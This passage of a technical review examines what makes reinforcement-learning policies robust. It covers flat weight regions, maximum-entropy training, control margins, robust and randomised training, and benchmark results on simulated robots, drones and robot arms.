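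With ordinary training, the success rate in the store fell from 57 per cent to 2 per cent after pruning and to 45 per cent after rounding. Adding equal Gaussian noise to all channels during training did not help. The success rate was then 51 per cent before either change, under 1 per cent after pruning and 40 per cent after rounding. A version of SAM did no better, with corresponding rates of 52, under 1 and 35 per cent.

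Scaling the noise to sensitivity did help, with less noise on the channels where a small change affects the training objective most. This version reached 60 per cent undamaged, 12 per cent after pruning and 56 per cent after rounding. Wang and colleagues argue that in a long task one wrong early action can ruin the whole attempt, so heavy noise on sensitive channels spoils the training. Their results are averages over three training runs. At 4 bits, every version collapsed in the store.

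The effect of the same damage also depended on the task. Rounding the weights to 6 bits reduced the ordinarily trained agent's success rate by a fifth in the store, but barely changed it in the household tasks, where it fell from 87.6 to 87.0 per cent. A rounding scheme that is safe for one task may therefore be unsafe for another, even with the same kind of network and training method.

### Retraining without forgetting

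Retraining changes a policy's weights on purpose. If the new weights still lie inside the region that solves the old task, the policy keeps the old skill while it gains the new one. Nisioti and colleagues tested this idea on the task sequences described earlier. They moved each layer's weights in random directions by a tenth of the layer's norm, then measured the fraction of altered policies that solved both the current task and the next one. They called this fraction the shared neighbourhood.

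Methods with larger shared neighbourhoods scored better on continual learning, both overall and within the evolutionary and policy-gradient families. The score is the return on each task just after training on it, minus the return lost by the end of the run. In eight of the eighteen settings, an evolution strategy had the best score, with a significant lead over every policy-gradient method. No policy-gradient method had such a lead in any setting.

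Part of the correlation is automatic, because a method that never learns a task has no copies that solve it, which lowers both numbers. Wide neighbourhoods alone also don't prevent forgetting. The genetic algorithm had the second-widest neighbourhoods but forgot more than the evolution strategy in every setting. Nisioti and colleagues attribute this to its widely spread population. After the task switches, a distant member that happens to solve the new task can take over, and the population leaves the shared region.

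A flat region can even stop learning. When the meaning of the actions was reversed in two of the tasks, the evolution strategy's sampled copies of the policy all scored almost the same, so the update had no clear direction and the policy learned only one of the two versions.

Retraining by gradient descent poses a stiffer test than random noise, since it pushes the weights in whichever direction suits the new task. Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, prepared language models for this by considering the worst case. They maximised the lowest reward among all policies within a set distance of the current one, where distance means how much the probabilities of the model's answers change. For a small radius ρ, this amounts to maximising approximately

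mean reward − √(2ρ · variance of the reward)

so training favours models whose answers are consistently good. Models trained this way kept more of their safety behaviour after later fine-tuning. In another test, a model trained on mathematics and then fine-tuned to write code kept 22 per cent higher accuracy in mathematics than one trained with the standard method. Sabbaghi and colleagues stress that this is a different kind of flatness from flatness in weights, because the neighbourhood consists of behaviours.

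### How a weight change resembles an action change

When a motor malfunctions, the policy's weights are intact but the action is wrong. *Flat Reward in Policy Parameter Space Implies Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Lee and Yoon, 2025) provides the theorem that connects errors in weights to errors in actions.

Their definitions are strict. Weights θ\* are an "E-flat" maximum if the return stays at exactly r\* for every weight change of length up to E, and drops for some longer change. A policy is "Δ-action robust" if the return stays at r\* when disturbances of length up to Δ are added to its actions, and drops for some larger disturbance. Their proposition states that an E-flat maximum gives a policy that is Δ\*-action robust, where

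Δ\* ≤ ‖J(θ\*)‖ · E + O(E²)

J is the Jacobian of the actions with respect to the weights, and ‖J‖ is the most it can stretch a weight change. The last term is a correction that becomes negligible for small E. The proof has four steps:

1. Assume the network outputs an average action, and the policy draws its actual action from a Gaussian of fixed width around that average.
2. Change the weights by ε. The average action in state s then moves by about δ = J(s)ε, whose length is at most ‖J‖E.
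3. Moving the centre of a Gaussian by δ has the same effect as drawing from the original Gaussian and adding δ.
4. Since the maximum is flat, the return with the changed weights is still r\*. The return with the disturbance δ must therefore be r\* as well.

The proof shows that a disturbance is harmless if some small weight change would have produced it. It then concludes that every disturbance of length up to ‖J‖E is harmless, which doesn't follow. Suppose a robot has two motors, and weight changes of length up to 0.01 can move the first motor's command by 0.1 but the second's by only 0.005. Then ‖J‖E is 0.1, but flatness doesn't show that a disturbance of 0.05 on the second motor is harmless, because no weight change that small would produce it. A radius that holds in all directions depends on the direction in which weight changes move the commands least, which here gives 0.005.

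*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* also assumes that the Jacobian has full row rank, so that weight changes can move the action in every direction. The Jacobian's smallest singular value then can't be zero, but it can still be tiny.

The inequality puts an upper limit on the tolerated radius, which even a policy that tolerates no disturbance satisfies. An engineer needs a lower limit, a size of disturbance that is certain to be safe.

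The simplest disturbance adds a constant offset to every action, as a servo with a slightly wrong zero point does. Many networks end by adding a separate constant, or bias, to each motor command. Changing these biases by δ shifts every action by exactly δ, so an E-flat policy with such biases tolerates any constant offset of length up to E. Similarly, making the last layer's weights and biases 3 per cent larger imitates a motor that is always 3 per cent too strong.

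A jittery motor produces a different error each time the robot is in the same state, whereas a fixed weight change always produces the same shift. An adversary could also push one way in one posture and the opposite way in an almost identical one. Only a large weight change could make a smooth network's output change that sharply between such similar postures.

The return can be flat because weight changes hardly alter the actions, or because altered actions hardly alter the return. Only the second makes a policy robust to bad motors. Lee and Yoon recommend limiting the Jacobian, for example by penalising large weights, and suggest that SAM does this too. But with a smaller Jacobian, the same weight changes produce smaller action changes, so a flat return is weaker evidence that the policy can tolerate bad motors.

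Lee and Yoon offer only an "informal link" for altered physics. Different physics leads to different states and so to different rewards, which they expect a flat maximum to tolerate. They don't explain why the changes in reward caused by new physics should resemble those caused by new weights. Sometimes they do, as when a worn motor delivers 90 per cent of the commanded torque, which has the same effect as scaling the action. A heavier torso is only partly like this. It resembles weaker legs when the robot pushes off, but it also carries more momentum into each step, whatever the motors do.

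### The evidence on noisy motors, mass and friction

Lee and Yoon tested the idea on three simulated robots: HalfCheetah, the one-legged Hopper and the two-legged Walker2d. They trained policies with PPO and with PPO plus SAM, using the same settings and undisturbed physics. They then added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 to the motor commands, which run from −1 to 1, or changed the torso's mass or the ground friction. The table gives average returns before and after each change, and the share retained.

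| Change | Robot | PPO | PPO with SAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action noise 0.2 | HalfCheetah | 4,758 → 1,469 (31%) | 6,523 → 4,949 (76%) |
| | Hopper | 3,217 → 1,467 (46%) | 3,766 → 2,312 (61%) |
| | Walker2d | 4,883 → 607 (12%) | 5,129 → 2,033 (40%) |
| Mass × 1.2 | HalfCheetah | 4,837 → 3,865 (80%) | 6,562 → 6,210 (95%) |
| | Hopper | 3,215 → 1,556 (48%) | 3,499 → 3,508 (100%) |
| | Walker2d | 4,957 → 782 (16%) | 5,205 → 5,284 (102%) |
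| Friction × 0.88 | HalfCheetah | 4,723 → 4,774 (101%) | 6,562 → 6,539 (100%) |
| | Hopper | 3,075 → 1,580 (51%) | 3,500 → 2,728 (78%) |
| | Walker2d | 4,996 → 4,756 (95%) | 5,073 → 5,134 (101%) |

The difference is clearest on Walker2d with a torso 20 per cent heavier, where plain PPO lost 84 per cent of its return and the policy trained with SAM lost none. The tests with lower friction were much less informative, because plain PPO lost nothing on HalfCheetah and 5 per cent on Walker2d, which left SAM little to improve. Hopper was the only environment where plain PPO lost enough return to test whether SAM helps with lower friction.

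Training with SAM did not make the Hopper policy robust to every change in friction. When friction was 24 per cent higher than normal, the policy's return fell by more than half, from 3,588 to 1,571. The return of the policy trained with plain PPO fell further, from 3,169 to 581.

The proposition cannot explain the results with action noise, because the noise was redrawn at every step, which no fixed weight change could reproduce. A small navigation task suggests a better explanation. Lee and Yoon had an agent travel to a goal past two obstacles with a narrow gap between them. The agent trained with plain PPO took the shortest path, close to the obstacles, while the one trained with PPO and SAM kept a wider margin. Changing the weights shifts the path, so training that penalises sensitivity to weights favours paths that can shift without a collision. The same margin helps against a sideways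 push from any source, including jitter. A walker may have similar margins in how high it lifts its feet or how far it leans. If this is right, transfer depends on whether the new disturbance reduces the same margin.

The flatness measurements are less consistent with the idea that flatness alone produces the robustness. SAM lowered the largest curvature of the objective by a factor of 55 on HalfCheetah and 27 on Walker2d, but only from 131 to 81 on Hopper. Yet the share of return that Hopper retained under added mass rose from 48 to 100 per cent, a larger gain than HalfCheetah's. Plain PPO's Hopper policy was also flatter than the SAM policies for the other two robots, but it lost half its return when the mass or the friction changed. Curvature depends on the task and on the size of the rewards, so comparing different robots is risky. Still, if flatness alone were responsible, a larger change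 in flatness should usually have brought a larger gain.

SAM's policies also had higher returns before any disturbance. In the HalfCheetah action-noise test, SAM's undisturbed return was 37 per cent higher than plain PPO's, so SAM may have helped partly by training a better runner. The Humanoid experiment avoided this problem by comparing policies of equal skill. In the Walker2d mass test, the undisturbed returns differed by only 5 per cent, too little to explain why one policy collapsed under the load and the other was unaffected.

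The study covers three simulated robots with five training runs per method, and its table gives averages without any measure of spread. On Hopper, SAM gave little benefit with a neighbourhood radius of 0.005, worked best at 0.01 and made training unstable at 0.05. In a second comparison, TRPO with SAM kept 72 per cent of its return on HalfCheetah under action noise, against 31 per cent without SAM. But the published results for plain TRPO under changed mass and friction are identical to PPO's to the last digit, which suggests a copying error, so they can't count as a second test under those changes.

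The baseline RARL, which trains against an adversary that disturbs the robot, kept 99 per cent of its return on Walker2d with the heavier torso. SAM's result there is remarkable mainly because SAM trained without any disturbance to the robot.

Nisioti and colleagues found related evidence for evolution strategies by measuring a policy's return on the next task immediately after a switch, before any further training. The evolution strategy had the highest return in ten of fourteen settings, and in eight of them its return was significantly higher than that of every policy-gradient method. Some switches changed the physics, while others changed the sensor readings or what the actions did. In settings that alternated between two tasks, though, the policy had usually already trained on the next task, so a high return may reflect good memory. No method could solve an unseen level of the physics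 puzzles in Kinetix.

### The rescaling objection

A simple construction shows that the size of the weight change a policy tolerates cannot determine how it copes with the physical world. Take a policy with a single ReLU unit, whose action for an input x is

a = v · max(0, w · x)

A network with w = 1 and v = 1 turns an input of 1 into an action of 1. A second network with w = 10 and v = 0.1 gives the same action as the first for every input. Adding 0.02 to v in both networks raises the first network's action for an input of 1 from 1 to 1.02, and the second's from 1 to 1.2.

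Two robots running these networks would move identically if no one disturbed the weights. They would slip on the same patches of ice and fall under the same loads, so their environment robustness is equal. But an error in v does ten times as much damage in the second network. An engineer could convert one network into the other after training, and a large enough factor would make the policy look arbitrarily fragile. Laurent Dinh and colleagues made this argument for image classifiers in 2017, as Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025) recount in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*.

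Any link between weight robustness and environment robustness must therefore account for the scale of the weights, as the product ‖J‖E in Lee and Yoon's proposition does. Suppose the robot tolerates an action error of 0.1 at an input of 1. The first network has a Jacobian of norm 1.4 and tolerates weight changes of about 0.07. The second has a Jacobian of norm 10 and tolerates about 0.01. Both products are 0.1. The largest curvature, which Lee and Yoon used to measure flatness, does not account for the scale of the weights.

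The objection holds exactly only for units like ReLU. Lee and Yoon used tanh units, which don't allow exact rescaling. But tanh is nearly linear for small inputs, so rescaling works approximately there.

One answer is to scale the noise to the weights. Nisioti and colleagues did this layer by layer, and the evolution strategy's neighbourhoods were still wider than PPO's in every setting. Rescaling just a few units within a layer can still shift the measure, because it changes those units' share of the layer's norm.

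In other measures, the scale of the weights cancels out. The Fisher–Rao norm, for example, multiplies each weight by the slope of the loss along that weight. If a weight becomes ten times larger and its slope ten times smaller, the product is unchanged. Relative flatness combines weights and curvature so that the effects of rescaling on each offset one another.

*SHAPO* notes that a sharpness-aware method can also define its neighbourhood by functional similarity, meaning how alike two networks' outputs are, rather than by the distance between their weights. The distance that Sabbaghi and colleagues used for language models is of this type. Under such a distance, the two one-unit networks above would correctly be at distance zero.

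These answers deal with the rescaling trick, but they don't establish that flatter networks are better. Mason-Williams and colleagues applied the scale-adjusted measures to several image classifier architectures, trained with and without common regularization methods such as SAM, weight decay and data augmentation. The regularized networks were often sharper than the unregularized ones, yet more accurate and more robust to corrupted images. Flatter networks tended to have a smaller gap between performance on training images and on new ones when trained without regularization, but not when trained with SAM and data augmentation.

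Their explanation is that some functions are sharp because they are precise. In a simpler experiment, they moved two classes of points closer together, which forced the network to draw a tighter boundary. Sharpness rose even though the network still classified every point correctly. This experiment tested a classifier, so the result applies to control only by analogy. But a running policy that times each footfall exactly may also need a sharp maximum, and flattening it could slow the runner without making its gait safer.

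### Maximum-entropy training

Randomness in the actions offers another route to robustness. Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning adds a bonus for unpredictable behaviour to the reward:

J(π) = E[ Σₜ r(sₜ, aₜ) + α · H(π(·|sₜ)) ]

H is the entropy, which measures how widely the policy spreads its choices, and α sets the size of the bonus. When several actions are almost equally good, the policy learns to use all of them. This exposes it to new errors at every step, unlike a fixed weight change, so its training includes something like motor jitter.

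Eysenbach and Levine (2019), in *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?*, proved that this objective is equivalent to a game against an adversary who chooses the reward. The adversary in that game cannot touch the physics. Two years later, the same pair extended the result to physics. Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, proved that

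min J(π; p̃, r) ≥ exp( J(π; p, r̄) + log T )

The left side is the worst result, including the entropy bonus, over a set of altered physics p̃. The right side is the result of training in the normal physics p with a different, pessimistic reward r̄, for episodes of T steps. Increasing the right side raises a lower bound on the worst-case result.

The pessimistic reward is

r̄ = (1/T) · log r + H[s′ | s, a]

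where the second term is the randomness of the physics itself. If the entropy terms are left out and the rewards are fixed, the floor equals T times the geometric mean of the rewards. Four steps with rewards of 2, 2, 2 and 0.02 have a sum of 6.02, but a floor of only about 2.5. A policy can't compensate for one disastrous step with several excellent ones, which is a sensible attitude for a walking robot.

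The adversary has a budget for altering the physics. Making a common training transition unlikely uses much of this budget, and the adversary can make large changes in a few states or small ones in many. For a policy choosing among a finite number of actions, Eysenbach and Levine showed that the budget is at least as large as the policy's total entropy over the episode. More random policies therefore have guarantees against larger changes, and Eysenbach and Levine emphasise that robustness requires a relatively large α.

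Several conditions limit how this proof applies to robots. The guarantee concerns the original reward r, but training must use r̄, which requires knowing how random the physics is. Ordinary maximum-entropy training on r carries no guarantee for r. The set of altered physics also depends on the trained policy, so an engineer cannot choose a range of payloads or friction in advance and train a policy guaranteed to handle it. Finally, the proof assumes that the randomness of the physics is finite in a technical sense, which excludes deterministic simulators with continuous states, including the one in Lee and Yoon's experiments.

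The proof covers only the random policy, but many researchers train a random policy and then run a fixed version that always takes the average or most likely action, as Eysenbach and Levine pointed out in 2019. Kresse and Lampert did this with their rounded controllers. In one of the 2021 experiments, a simulated arm pushed a puck to a goal, and the researchers added an obstacle after training. The random policy often got round it because it used many routes. The policy from standard training always used the same route and almost always hit the obstacle. A fixed version of the random policy would also follow one route, so it would avoid the obstacle only if that route happened to miss it.

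More recent evidence comes from policies whose training ended without the entropy bonus. In *Evidence on the Regularisation Properties of Maximum-Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, Hosseinkhan Boucher, Semeraro and Mathelin (2025) used PPO to control two chaotic systems, in which small errors grow quickly: the Lorenz system, a set of three equations, and the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, which describes unstable waves. They trained ten policies at each of five entropy settings, including one with no bonus, and then added noise to the observations.

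Policies trained with a moderate bonus lost less performance than those trained without one. Larger bonuses helped further on the Lorenz system, but on the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation the largest bonus made policies more fragile than a moderate one did. Raising α therefore doesn't always make a policy more robust, even though the 2021 proof ties a larger guarantee to more entropy. The proof also concerns altered physics rather than the noisy sensors tested in the experiment.

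The bonus in this experiment shrank steadily and reached zero a quarter of the way through training. After that, training used the same ordinary objective for all the policies, so the robustness can't come from an entropy term in the final objective. Hosseinkhan Boucher and colleagues looked for the cause in the weights. The more robust policies tended to have a smaller product of layer norms, which limits how sharply the actions can respond to the observations. Their action probabilities also tended to be less sensitive to changes in the weights. Early randomness seems to have led to smoother policies, which stayed smooth after the randomness had gone.

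## Training for changes in the physical environment

Flat regions of weight space can make a policy tolerant of new physics, but this tolerance is a by-product, and nobody can predict which changes it will cover. An engineer who expects heavier loads or wet floors can train for them directly by varying the simulator's physics. Control engineers encountered the underlying problem, a controller that fits its model too closely, decades before anyone trained a neural network to walk.

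### Gain and phase margins

A balancing controller repeatedly measures an error and sends a correction. This loop is stable if errors die out rather than grow. Gain and phase margins describe how far the real loop can differ from its model before becoming unstable.

The gain margin is the range of factors by which the strength of the corrections can change. With a gain margin of 0.5 to 2, the motors can deliver anything from half to double the expected force.

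If a correction for a swaying robot arrives half a cycle late, it pushes in the direction of the sway and makes it worse. The phase margin is the extra lag, in degrees of a 360° cycle, that the loop can tolerate at the frequency where a signal returns from one trip round the loop with its size unchanged. If that frequency is 2 cycles per second, a phase margin of 60° is a sixth of a cycle, or 83 milliseconds of extra delay. A margin of 9° allows only 12.5 milliseconds, less than the longest delay in *CAP*'s training ranges for the G1.

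### Optimal controllers without a margin

The linear quadratic regulator is the best controller for a machine with a linear model and a fully measured state when the goal is to minimise a weighted sum of squared errors and squared control effort. It stays stable if its gain is multiplied by any factor above one half, or if the loop acquires up to 60° of phase lag.

Sensors on real machines rarely measure every quantity the controller needs. The usual extension adds a Kalman filter, which estimates the missing quantities from noisy measurements and a model of how the machine responds to commands. The resulting linear quadratic Gaussian (LQG) controller is optimal for its model, but *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) shows that it has no guaranteed margins.

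Doyle's counterexample has two state variables, one command and one noisy measurement. Let m be the true strength of the motor divided by its strength in the model. The loop can be stable only if

1 + (1 − m) · d · f > 0, where d = 2 + √(4 + σ) and f = 2 + √(4 + q)

Here σ is the strength of the random disturbances in the model, and q is the penalty on errors relative to the penalty on effort. The condition means that m must stay below 1 + 1/(d·f). The motor can be at most 5.6 per cent stronger than the model assumes when q and σ both equal 1, and at most 0.01 per cent stronger when both equal 10,000. An engineer who penalises errors more heavily and plans for stronger disturbances therefore gets a controller that tolerates less error in the assumed motor strength.

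The filter is the weak point because it uses the model's motor strength to predict the effect of each command. If the real motor is stronger, the filter estimates the state incorrectly, and the controller acts on that estimate.

*Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement learning* (2018) gives a discrete-time version of the example. Its optimal controller tolerates a motor that is 2 per cent too weak but not one that is 0.1 per cent too strong. A learning algorithm that used the same cost as its reward and trained perfectly would arrive at the same controller, so more training on the nominal model would not help.

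Doyle showed that an LQG controller can be fragile even though it is optimal, and concluded that engineers must test the margins of each design. For a neural policy, they can test these margins by experiment. *Robust Model-free Reinforcement Learning with Multi-objective Bayesian Optimization* (2019) describes how to estimate a delay margin without a model. The tester starts the machine near its resting point, feeds the controller observations that are d steps old, and checks whether the machine settles. The largest d at which it still settles is the estimated delay margin, which holds only near that resting point.

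Controllers for fragile machines are also hard to learn from data. In *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers*, Lee, Tsiamis and colleagues (2026) proved a lower bound on how much worse a linear controller learned from recorded data performs than the optimal one. The bound rises with the curvature of the cost with respect to errors in the model's parameters, and falls as the data become more informative about those parameters. It is high for variants of Doyle's example, so any algorithm needs a great deal of data to control them well. The bound still applies when the controller is given a history of past measurements, a common remedy in reinforcement learning. Lee and colleagues recommend collecting data that are informative about the parameters the task depends on, and designing the machine to be easier to control.

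### Bode's integral

Some limits apply to every controller. Let S(ω) be the effect of a disturbance at frequency ω with feedback, divided by its effect without feedback. Feedback suppresses the disturbance where S is below 1 and amplifies it where S is above 1. For a machine and controller that are each stable on their own, Bode's integral is

∫₀^∞ ln|S(ω)| dω = 0

A controller that suppresses disturbances at some frequencies must therefore amplify them at others. If a controller halves disturbances between 0 and 1 cycle per second, it must double them over a band of equal width, or amplify them by 19 per cent over a band four times as wide. According to Chen's *Principles of feedback design*, this form of the law requires the response round the loop to fall off quickly enough at high frequencies. Practical mechanical systems usually meet this condition.

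For a machine that falls over without control, the right-hand side is π times the sum of the rates at which its unstable motions grow, rather than zero. Stein (2003), a control engineer, calls the conserved quantity "dirt" because a designer can move it from one frequency to another but never get rid of it. Motors and sensors respond predictably only up to some frequency, so the designer has to fit all of it below that frequency and can't spread it thinly over an infinite range, as the theory would allow.

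Stein illustrates this by balancing a stick on one hand. A stick of length L falls at a rate p = √(g/L), where g is the acceleration of gravity, and a person can respond to movements of up to about 2 cycles per second, or Ω = 12.6 radians per second. If the person spreads the amplification evenly, it is exp(πp/Ω), or 2.2 for a stick one metre long, 4.8 for 25 centimetres and 12 for 10 centimetres. When amplification is this large, slight imperfections are enough to make the loop unstable, which is why nobody can balance a pencil this way.

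The law is exact for linear loops with one command and one measurement, so it describes a neural walking policy only approximately, near a steady gait. Even so, it suggests a risk in training against a narrow range of disturbances. A policy that learned to resist slow pushes might have become more sensitive to fast vibration, and a test with only slow pushes would show the improvement but miss the added sensitivity.

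### The robust Markov decision process

A robust Markov decision process replaces the single physics P of ordinary reinforcement learning with a set 𝒫 of possible physics. Training looks for the policy with the best worst case:

max over π of min over P in 𝒫 of J(π, P)

If the states and actions are few enough to list, an algorithm can solve this much as it would solve an ordinary decision process:

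1. Start with a guess for the value of every state, meaning the return the policy can expect from there.
2. For each state and action, compute the expected reward plus the discounted value of the next state under every physics in the set, and keep the lowest result.
3. Give each state the value of the action whose lowest result is highest.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the values stop changing.

Step 2 lets the physics change from one state to the next. For a walking robot, the floor can become slippery under whichever foot is about to push off. This assumption is more pessimistic than unknown but constant friction, so the policy may be more careful than necessary.

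A humanoid has too many states to list, so practical methods approximate the minimum. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* does this for disturbed actions instead of changed physics. Its algorithm keeps two estimates of value, one for normal conditions and one for the worst action offset within a fixed size. It searches for that offset by gradient descent. The policy is trained to maximise ω times the normal estimate plus 1 − ω times the worst-case estimate. If improving the two estimates would push the policy's weights in opposite directions, the algorithm removes from each change the part that conflicts with the other.

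### Domain randomisation

Domain randomisation replaces the worst case with an average:

max over π of E[ J(π, P) ], with P drawn from a distribution D

It needs only a small addition to ordinary training:

1. Choose a range for each uncertain quantity, such as mass, friction or motor delay.
2. At the start of each episode, draw a value for each quantity and set the simulator accordingly.
3. Run the policy without telling it the values.
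4. Update the weights as usual, so that they improve the return averaged over all the draws.

An evolution strategy averages the return over altered weights in the same way that this method averages it over altered physics.

Randomising one quantity during training can prepare a policy for errors in several others. The drone policy in *Quadrotor Navigation using Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information* (2025) outputs a desired thrust per unit of mass, which the drone's software converts to motor commands. If the software assumes the wrong mass or thrust coefficient, or the battery is weak, the actual thrust consistently differs from the desired thrust. Randomising gravity creates a similar mismatch, so the policy has to learn to correct its thrust using the drone's measured velocity.

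### Robust adversarial reinforcement learning

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Google Brain proposed robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL) in 2017. A second network, the adversary, applies forces to the robot and receives the negative of the robot's reward. Training alternates between the two:

1. Hold the adversary fixed and train the policy to earn a high return despite the forces.
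2. Hold the policy fixed and train the adversary to lower that return, with a limit on the size of its forces.
3. Repeat until neither improves much.

The engineer has to choose where the forces act and how large they can be, but doesn't need to list masses and frictions, because many changes in physics have the same effect as an extra force. For example, a slippery floor acts like a force that pushes the foot sideways. However, the adversary learns which forces to apply by trial and error and may miss the most damaging one, so the policy's worst-case performance isn't guaranteed.

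A strong adversary can also prevent learning. Wang and Liu (2025), in *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation*, trained agents for a cooking game and then chose the most harmful places to leave stray onions and dishes in the kitchen. Agents disabled by these changes may earn no reward, and without reward, reinforcement learning can't improve them. Wang and Liu therefore trained the agents to act in the altered kitchens much as they had in the normal one, and then returned to reinforcement learning. The resulting agents were more robust and could even do better in the unaltered kitchen.

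Training against an adversary does not always beat ordinary training. *Benchmarking Robustness of Reinforcement Learning Approaches using safe-control-gym* (Glossop, 2022) compared RARL, a variant of RARL with several adversaries, and two ordinary algorithms on balancing a pole on a cart. RARL did best when random noise disturbed the motor, but PPO, which had trained without disturbances, was best overall against sudden lasting pushes. The score is divided by the length of the run, so it can favour a controller that fails early, which may distort the rankings. A pole on a cart also has few hidden weaknesses for an adversary to find. In Lee and Yoon's test of a two-legged robot with a heavier torso, RARL held up far better than plain PPO.

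### The price of caution

To see how the choice of objective changes the result, suppose two walking policies earn the following returns on floors with three levels of friction. The dry floor is the nominal condition.

| Policy | Dry (friction 1.0) | Damp (0.7) | Wet (0.4) | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 100 | 90 | 20 | 70 | 20 |
| Careful | 80 | 70 | 50 | 67 | 50 |

Ordinary training on the dry floor favours the fast policy, as does domain randomisation that draws the three floors equally often. A robust Markov decision process favours the careful policy. RARL would also favour the careful policy if the adversary's forces could reproduce the wet floor's effects and the adversary found those forces.

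The careful policy scores 20 points lower than the other policy on every dry day and 30 points higher on every wet one. Under randomisation, the choice between them depends on how often the engineer draws each floor. If dry and damp floors remain equally common, the careful policy has the higher average once wet floors make up more than 40 per cent of the draws. An engineer could also blend the nominal return with the worst case, using a weight like the ω described above. The careful policy then scores higher if the nominal return has a weight below 0.6.

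Widening the set does not always make the policy better. Suppose the engineer adds ice, on which both policies fall immediately and earn 0, and also considers a third policy that stands still and earns 10 on every floor. The worst cases are now 0, 0 and 10, so the robust objective selects the policy that stands still. Domain randomisation is less sensitive to one impossible floor, because a zero for both walking policies lowers their averages by the same proportion.

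A set that is too narrow causes the opposite problem. If the engineer had stopped at friction 0.7, the worst-case returns would have been 90 for the fast policy and 70 for the other, and the fast policy would have ranked first under all three criteria. Its return would then have dropped to 20 on the first wet floor, and no calculation over the listed floors would have shown this.

### Randomisation on racing drones

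Ferede, Blaha and colleagues (2025), in *One Net to Rule Them All*, measured this trade-off on two physical racing quadcopters, a 3-inch and a 5-inch, which flew a figure-eight through seven gates. They estimated each drone's thrust, drag and motor response from manual flights. They then trained small networks in simulation with PPO, randomly varying each estimate by up to 0, 10, 20 or 30 per cent. They also trained a "general" network on wider ranges that covered both drones.

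Each network flew the 3-inch drone three times for 12 seconds. The table gives the average reward in flight and in simulated runs from the same starting positions.

| Randomisation | Reward in simulation | Reward in flight | Gates passed in flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81 | 8 | 5 to 7 |
| 10% | 78 | 60 | 38 to 39 |
| 20% | 70 | 56 | 35 to 36 |
| 30% | 61 | 54 | 37 |
| General | 70 | 49 | 31 |

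The network trained without randomisation performed best in simulation but was useless in real flight. This is a practical example of what Doyle warned about, though the cause may differ. More randomisation narrowed the gap between simulation and flight from 73 points to 7, but also made the drone slower. With 30 per cent randomisation, the reward in flight was a tenth lower than with 10 per cent. The best amount was therefore 10 per cent, the smallest that Ferede and colleagues tried above zero. That may have been enough only because they had first measured the drones carefully. Three flights per network also can't show how much the results would vary if they repeated the training.

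In simulation, the networks tuned for one drone crashed in 99.8 to 100 per cent of runs on the other, even when trained with 30 per cent randomisation. For the 3-inch drone, whose thrust parameter is 14.3, that randomisation reached values of at most 18.6, well below the 5-inch drone's 27.1. The general network, trained on values from 10 to 30, crashed in 5.4 per cent of runs on the 3-inch drone and 1.2 per cent on the 5-inch drone. Its reward on the 5-inch drone was 77, compared with 99 for the network tuned for that drone without randomisation.

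In principle, a policy could avoid this drawback by identifying the drone it is flying and adapting to it. Ferede and colleagues gave the general network its recent actions, its recent states or the drone's true parameters, but none of these clearly improved the reward within the same training time. They had not expected this result and suggest that longer training might change it.

Humanoid projects from 2026, such as *CAP* and the multi-gait project, also use randomisation. A successful run on hardware shows that a network can handle real physics, but attributing that success to randomisation requires a comparison with an unrandomised network, as in the drone experiments.

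### LIBERO-Pro2.0

Robot arms that follow written instructions face a wider range of changes than racing drones, and most of those changes reach the policy through its cameras. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) tests such policies on an extended version of LIBERO, a set of 40 simulated tabletop tasks like putting a bowl on a plate. Many policies now solve nearly all the original tasks, but some of this success seemed to come from repeating learned movements regardless of the scene or instruction. Policies still made the grasping movement after the researchers removed the target object, and moved the arm almost as before when the instruction was replaced with meaningless text.

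The benchmark has 22 static changes, present when an episode begins, and 20 runtime changes, which happen while the arm is working. The changes include moved objects, obstacles, shifted cameras, poor images, delayed commands, dropped objects and reworded instructions. The researchers reviewed 1,648 altered versions of the tasks in six rounds to check that each could still be completed. They tested 17 policies on eight of the 40 tasks. Most of the policies are vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction into arm movements. Some also predict how the scene will change.

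Success rates without disturbances ranged from 63.8 to 98.5 per cent. Runtime changes lowered them by 26.5 percentage points on average, and static changes by 32.1. The table shows six of the policies.

| Policy | Nominal (%) | Static changes (%) | Runtime changes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LingBot-VA | 98.5 | 68.7 | 81.8 |
| FastWAM | 97.8 | 55.9 | 70.1 |
| MolmoAct2 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 76.9 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 58.9 | 64.6 |
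| π0.5 | 93.3 | 66.7 | 73.8 |
| π0 | 63.8 | 38.6 | 35.3 |

FastWAM ranked second of the 17 policies under nominal conditions, fifth under runtime changes and joint tenth under static ones. With poor image quality, it succeeded in about 10 per cent of trials, the lowest rate of any policy. π0.5, which has a lower nominal score, succeeded in 92 per cent. Two policies designed for robustness lost 27.8 and 29.7 points under runtime changes, slightly more than average.

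The size of a drop in success rate can be misleading on its own, because a policy with a lower initial rate has fewer points to lose. Under runtime changes, π0 lost fewer points than OpenVLA-OFT (28.4 versus 32.5) but a larger share of its successes (almost half versus a third).

Timing faults caused some of the worst failures, as expected from the theory of phase margins. With a fixed fault, such as a constant delay or a changed control rate, 15 of the 17 policies succeeded in at most 5 per cent of trials. Temporary delays did much less harm. π0.5, for instance, succeeded in 87.5 per cent of trials with a temporary delay and 0.8 per cent with a fixed timing fault. The comparison isn't exact, because the fixed faults included more than delay, but a policy that copes with temporary delays may still fail when the delay is constant.

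Seeing the change did not always help either. In one experiment, the researchers briefly froze the camera image just before an obstacle appeared in the arm's path. Four of the five policies tested succeeded more often with the frozen image than with a live one. Cosmos Policy succeeded 50 per cent of the time with the frozen image and 9 per cent with the live one. Seeing something unfamiliar seems to have disrupted these four policies more than the physical obstacle did.

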